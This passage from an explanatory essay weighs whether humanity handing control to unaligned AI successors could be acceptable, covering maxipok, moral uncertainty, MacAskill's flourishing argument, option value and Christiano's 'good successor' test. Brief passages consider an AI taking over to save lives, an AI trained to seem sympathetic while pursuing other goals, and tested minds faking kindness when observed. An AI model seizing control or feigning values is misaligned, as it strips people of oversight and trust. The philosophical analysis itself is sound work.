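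Another possible reason for Dichotomy is that value may have a low ceiling. A hundred billion people living free and happy lives seems close to the best possible future. Few of us would give that up for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If that is right, most decent futures could be near the ceiling. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be, since ten times as many tormented beings seem about ten times as bad. The universe has about 10^22 reachable star systems. If happiness stops adding value after one of them while misery keeps adding up across them all, even a chance of slightly more than 1 in 10^22 of the worst future would make human survival worse in expectation than extinction, a conclusion Maxipok's supporters are unlikely to welcome.

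Dichotomy might also hold if the best use of matter and energy were thousands of times better than any ordinary use. Successors who didn't find that use or didn't care about it would produce almost no value by comparison. There is some evidence that experiences vary this much. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

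But an experience twice as good is still far from one a thousand times as good. The paper describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible, with no net happiness or unhappiness for the rest of the ten years. Three days are slightly less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years seems to think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best moments of their life. People could be wrong about this, because nobody has had such an experience and humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible.

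Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the others, a future can fall anywhere between worthless and perfect. Different groups might control different parts of the universe, and if successors who knew the best use and cared about it held 30 per cent of the resources, the future would be worth about 30 per cent as much as a perfect one. Small changes in the groups' shares would then matter, though someone following maxipok would ignore them. Uncertainty also makes Dichotomy harder to rely on, because anyone who gives some probability to futures of middling value has to take them into account.

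These objections are stronger against maxipok as a strict rule than as a rough guide. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* roughly accepts Dichotomy and still rejects the strict rule, but thinks maxipok may be useful as a rule of thumb. The rule of thumb seems reasonable when two policies lead to futures of similar quality. It is much less useful for deciding whether to accept disempowerment, because people disagree about how good that future would be.

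### When people are unsure about morality

Uncertainty about *v* can be factual or moral. People may not know whether the successors would feel anything, or they may know what the successors would feel but not how much it matters. If the uncertainty is moral, the three possible values of D could represent three moral views.

| View of D | Probability that the view is right | Value of D | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
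|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy successors make up for much of the loss | 70% | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| They make up for none of it | 20% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A future of human subjection is worse than an empty one | 10% | −1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |

One rule is to act on the view you think most likely, which favours policy 2. This rule is simple but ignores how much is at stake on the other views. Policy 2 is better by 0.16 on the 70 per cent view but worse by 0.80 on the 10 per cent view.

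Another rule is to take the average across all the views, weighted by their probabilities. This gives 0.332 for policy 1 and 0.324 for policy 2, as before. But averaging requires a common scale of value, and the views don't come with one. The table assumes that A is better than X by the same amount on every view. Someone could assume instead that the difference between the best and worst outcomes is the same on every view. The third view's numbers then have to be halved, because they run from −1 to 1, while the others run from 0 to 1. The averages become 0.322 for policy 1 and 0.354 for policy 2, so policy 2 now ranks higher.

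If the 70 per cent view stays fixed, someone using the first scale should switch to policy 1 once the third view's probability exceeds about 8.7 per cent. On the second scale, the threshold is 26 per cent. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways to compare moral theories and says that philosophers have not agreed on one, or even on whether such comparisons are meaningful. This problem does not arise when the uncertainty is factual, because the scale of a single moral view then applies to every possibility.

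A moral parliament like the one Arbital uses for CEV could avoid some of these comparisons by bargaining. The delegates for the 70 per cent view could win a simple vote for policy 2, but the others might agree to support it in exchange for a guarantee that humans would govern themselves in their own territory. The majority would give up little, and the guarantee would remove much of the subjection that delegates for the third view fear. However, successors who no longer needed human consent after the handover might not keep the guarantee.

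### Whether an acceptable future is good enough

The example gives human control a value of 1, but humans might use their control badly. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes between "Surviving" (avoiding near-term catastrophe) and "Flourishing" (how good the future is if people avoid it). MacAskill argues that a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still lose most of what was possible.

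To illustrate this, he supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and that if it does, the future will be 10 per cent as good as it could be. Eliminating every catastrophe would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, because it would add 20 percentage points of survival to a future worth 10 per cent. Making the surviving futures perfect would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising their quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as eliminating every catastrophe.

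In a forum post on the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill suggests that our idea of utopia might be as limited as the medieval myth of Cockaigne, a land of plenty where people could eat as much as they liked and stay young. A medieval peasant might think that rich countries today are Cockaigne, but the people who live in them can see much room for improvement.

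He accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. In his model, extinction and a poor future are equally large problems when the chance of survival equals the share of possible value that survivors would achieve. If survivors would achieve 10 per cent, a poor future is the larger problem as long as the chance of survival is above 10 per cent. Someone who thinks humanity has a 5 per cent chance of surviving should then worry more about survival.

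MacAskill's two descriptions of survival also differ on disempowerment. The essay lists permanent disempowerment as a failure to survive. The forum post defines failure as being locked into a future of almost no value, and gives disempowerment by a valueless superintelligence as an example. By that definition, a flourishing civilisation of successors would not be a failure. Anyone who uses the model to compare A with D must first choose a definition, because using the essay's definition assumes part of the answer.

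The argument could support either side. If human control achieves only 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, *v* could be as high as 10 on the scale where A is worth 1. A 5 per cent chance that successors would achieve the best feasible future would then add 0.5 to the average value of D, which is more than enough by itself to favour policy 2 if D is never worse than nothing. But holding out for control could give people time to improve their own future. With *v* averaging 0.42, policy 1 would match policy 2 if that time let them raise the value of A under policy 1 from 10 per cent of the best feasible future to 11.7 per cent.

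MacAskill thinks the weakest part of his case is the claim that people can deliberately make the long-term future better. People know some ways to reduce pandemic risk, but much less about how to improve a civilisation millions of years from now. He also thinks that work on flourishing is more neglected than work on survival, because most people badly want to survive and few worry about subtle moral mistakes in the distant future. A commenter doubts that the wish to survive leads to much action, and points out that people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing, even though ageing has always killed nearly everyone who did not die of something else first.

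Another reply is that survival could be bad if the survivors create enormous suffering, whereas flourishing is good by definition. But policies that reliably produce flourishing are hard to find. Rights for digital minds might protect those minds but let them outvote humans, and commenters disagree about whether that would count against such rights if the digital minds were happy. So people who agree to aim for flourishing can still disagree about D.

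In a conversation cited in the same discussion, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Singer about a version of Williams's story in which the aliens might be happier on Earth than we are. Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, and Singer replied, "Okay, you've just met one." One commenter finds this chilling and compares it to pushing out Native Americans because the land could support more people. Another, who leans towards utilitarianism, replies that the example assumes we know the aliens would be happier, which people could almost never be sure of in practice. On this view, even people who don't believe in a right to stay have a reason to reject most real proposals of this kind.

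MacAskill wants people to aim first for "viatopia" rather than for one ideal future. Viatopia is a state in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In it, the risk of catastrophe is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully while many futures are still open. People would not have to know *v* yet, as long as they could still learn about it and act on what they learned.

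### The value of deciding later

Suppose a handover is worth either 1 or 0, with equal odds, and keeping control is worth 0.6. Handing over now has an expected value of 0.5, and never handing over is worth 0.6. If people instead study the question and learn the answer, they can hand over if successors are worth 1 and keep control if they are worth 0. The expected value is then:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

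Deciding later is therefore worth 0.2 more than the better of the two immediate choices. Reflection would lead to a handover half the time, so this gain doesn't depend on assuming that humans are better than successors.

Waiting might also lead to disaster. If there is a chance *r* of losing everything before people decide, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *r*), which is better than handing over control now unless *r* is more than 37.5 per cent. A person who would otherwise keep control forever should accept less risk if reflection creates dangers that they could have avoided. For example, people might have to build powerful AIs to study them, and the AIs might escape. Waiting would then have to be worth more than 0.6, so *r* would have to be below 25 per cent.

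People might also reflect and get the wrong answer. If they judge good and worthless successors correctly with the same probability, *q*, waiting is worth 0.3 + 0.5*q* before counting any risk of disaster. At 80 per cent accuracy, waiting is worth 0.7. Below 60 per cent, people would do better to keep control without trying to judge.

People also have to be willing to act on what they learn, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that they will be. If people always learned the truth but half the time refused to hand control to successors worth 1, the value of waiting would fall from 0.8 to 0.7. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, however, expects people who reflect heavily to become more altruistic.

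Human control has option value only if people avoid locking in decisions while they are still deciding what to do. A government that kept humans in charge but permanently divided up the galaxies would lose much of that option value. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests temporarily banning claims on resources in space, and having treaties on the rights of digital minds expire unless governments renew them. Such rules would delay good permanent decisions as well as bad ones, and a country that expected to win a race for the galaxies might refuse to sign.

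### Christiano's good successors

In 2018, Christiano asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He counts an AI as aligned if it is trying to do what you want, even if it buys you apples because it wrongly thinks you like them. An unaligned AI might still pursue its own goals in a way people would be happy with.

He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9. This threshold is much higher than the 1/3 in the policy example because the gamble is a much better alternative than policy 1. How good a successor has to be therefore depends partly on how likely people are to succeed without it.

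Christiano guessed that value in the lives and projects of unaligned AIs might recover 25 per cent of the expected value that people would lose by building them. He thought more reflection could lower this to 0 or raise it above 90 per cent. If we use his guess and set *v* to 0.25, policy 1 scores higher, by 0.325 to 0.275, but his range is wide enough to support either policy.

He warns against confusing two reasons for caring about an AI. An AI might be a moral patient that people should treat well and still want things that would make it a terrible ruler. A company could also train an AI to seem sympathetic even though it had the goals of an automated PepsiCo. People who doubted the AI might then look like moral monsters, which would make it harder to reflect on whether it deserved power.

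#### The golden rule and the simulated civilisation

Christiano still thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and his argument starts from the golden rule. He would hesitate to harm aliens to benefit people on Earth, for many of the same reasons he would not want one country to harm another. If alignment is very difficult, humans are in a similar position towards the AIs they could create. Humans hold power because they got here first, but refusing to share it might lead to extinction. A "good cosmic citizen" might hand over control to a decent alien mind instead of taking that risk.

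This argument is strongest if the AI comes from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity does, so Christiano imagines handing our planet over to the inhabitants of the simulated Earth described earlier. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and get a new one from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thinks that would be much better for everyone than a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

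The exchange would break down if selfish civilisations accepted new planets but kept their old ones, which his test for niceness is meant to prevent. A simulated civilisation would also have to test its own successors, because one that gave power to just anybody would pass humanity's planet on to a random stranger. If only one civilisation in ten passed the test, people would have to run the simulation ten times on average.

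A commenter pictures this as a chain in which control passes from one civilisation to the next until it reaches one that builds an aligned AI or goes extinct. Suppose each civilisation that passes the test has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, a 40 per cent chance of passing on control and a 10 per cent chance of dying out. If it always passes control to one like itself, the chance of eventual success is 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. If it instead passes control to a random civilisation, and only one in ten is like itself while the rest always fail, the chance is about 52 per cent.

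The tests would be hard to carry out. The simulated people might realise that somebody was watching and pretend to be kind. One commenter argues that a perfectly simulated civilisation must use less computing power than the one running it, so the testers would have to predict much of what it would do instead of watching it happen. Christiano answers that the testers could fake the results of the parts that need a lot of computing power and see how the simulated people reacted.

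#### Directly and indirectly good successors

In the comments, the computer engineer Wei Dai distinguishes two ways a successor could be good. A directly good successor does things in our part of the universe that are good by our values. An indirectly good successor gives us a reason to hand over control even if we don't much like what it does here, because our decision is connected to decisions that put AIs aligned with our values in charge somewhere else.

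That connection doesn't require a signal between the two places. Christiano uses updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which position it was in. Before you knew whether you were the simulator or the simulated, you might want both to be kind. Christiano thinks a similar argument could persuade someone who cares only about the effects they cause. You can't rule out that you are inside somebody else's simulation, and if you are, your willingness to hand over control may persuade them to give it to you.

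Dai worries that Christiano might count the golden rule twice, first by caring about aliens for their own sake and then by helping them because decision theory recommends it, which might make him too generous. Christiano replies that the golden rule is an intuition that comes before any clear separation between values and decision theory. If decision theory turned out to explain the intuition, he would give it less weight as evidence about his values, though he might accept some double counting.

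Christiano is weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors. Most people will find them the harder kind to accept, because giving up a real planet for a connection with unseen civilisations takes a lot of confidence in an unsettled theory. The argument also applies less well to AIs that companies train to do work, which might not make the same choice in our position. *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?* (Grilo, 2023) questions the usual view of disempowerment, and a commenter on the essay traces human altruism to reputation. Our ancestors needed others to trust them, and some people later extended the habit of helping to everybody. The commenter doubts that a randomly chosen AI would go through anything similar.

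#### Why he still prefers aligned AI

Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would let people think for longer and still choose successors later. He regards a good unaligned successor as a plan B in case alignment proves too difficult.

Suppose a successor is worth 1 if it is good and 0 otherwise, and the alternative is Christiano's gamble with a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. People would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the successor was good before handing over control. An aligned AI could also help them find out whether it was good, and keeping that option would raise the required certainty further.

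Grilo asks why an unaligned AI should have less option value than an aligned one. It might also keep thinking, and its values might improve over time, as he believes human values have. The reply to him is that an AI with randomly chosen values would probably lock them in. That may be right for an AI that wants to protect its goals, but it is a prediction about AIs and doesn't follow from their being unaligned. If an unaligned AI would change its mind in response to good reasons, some option value would survive the handover. But people could no longer decide which reasons were good, and they would have no remedy if the AI's reflection led it to terrible conclusions.

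Grilo also thinks people should align AI with what is impartially good instead of with human values. He doesn't take this as a reason to hurry, because he expects impartial alignment to be harder and take longer. Another commenter on his essay argues that a nice enough AI would understand that people don't want to lose power, so disempowering them unnecessarily would show that an AI was not nice. A takeover is useful evidence of this if the AI has other ways to prevent disasters, but weaker evidence if human control would lead to extinction, since even a kind AI might then take over to save people's lives.

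Plan B could also do harm outside humanity's own future. A commenter on Christiano's essay points out that an AI with no moral value could spread through space and take galaxies from valuable alien civilisations, whereas human extinction alone would leave those galaxies to them. X in the policy example would then have two versions. If every X were a human extinction that left room for aliens whose future would be worth 0.2, policy 1 would win by 0.462 to 0.434 with *v* at 0.42. If every X were an expanding AI that prevented the aliens from flourishing, policy 2 would still win. So people who want to insure against human extinction also need to know whether a failed successor would stay on Earth.

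Christiano's best guess in 2018 was that the most important question in moral philosophy to work on was which AIs are good successors. Many moral questions can wait until people have built an aligned AI, but if they fail to build one and have to choose a successor, they will need to have answered this one by then.
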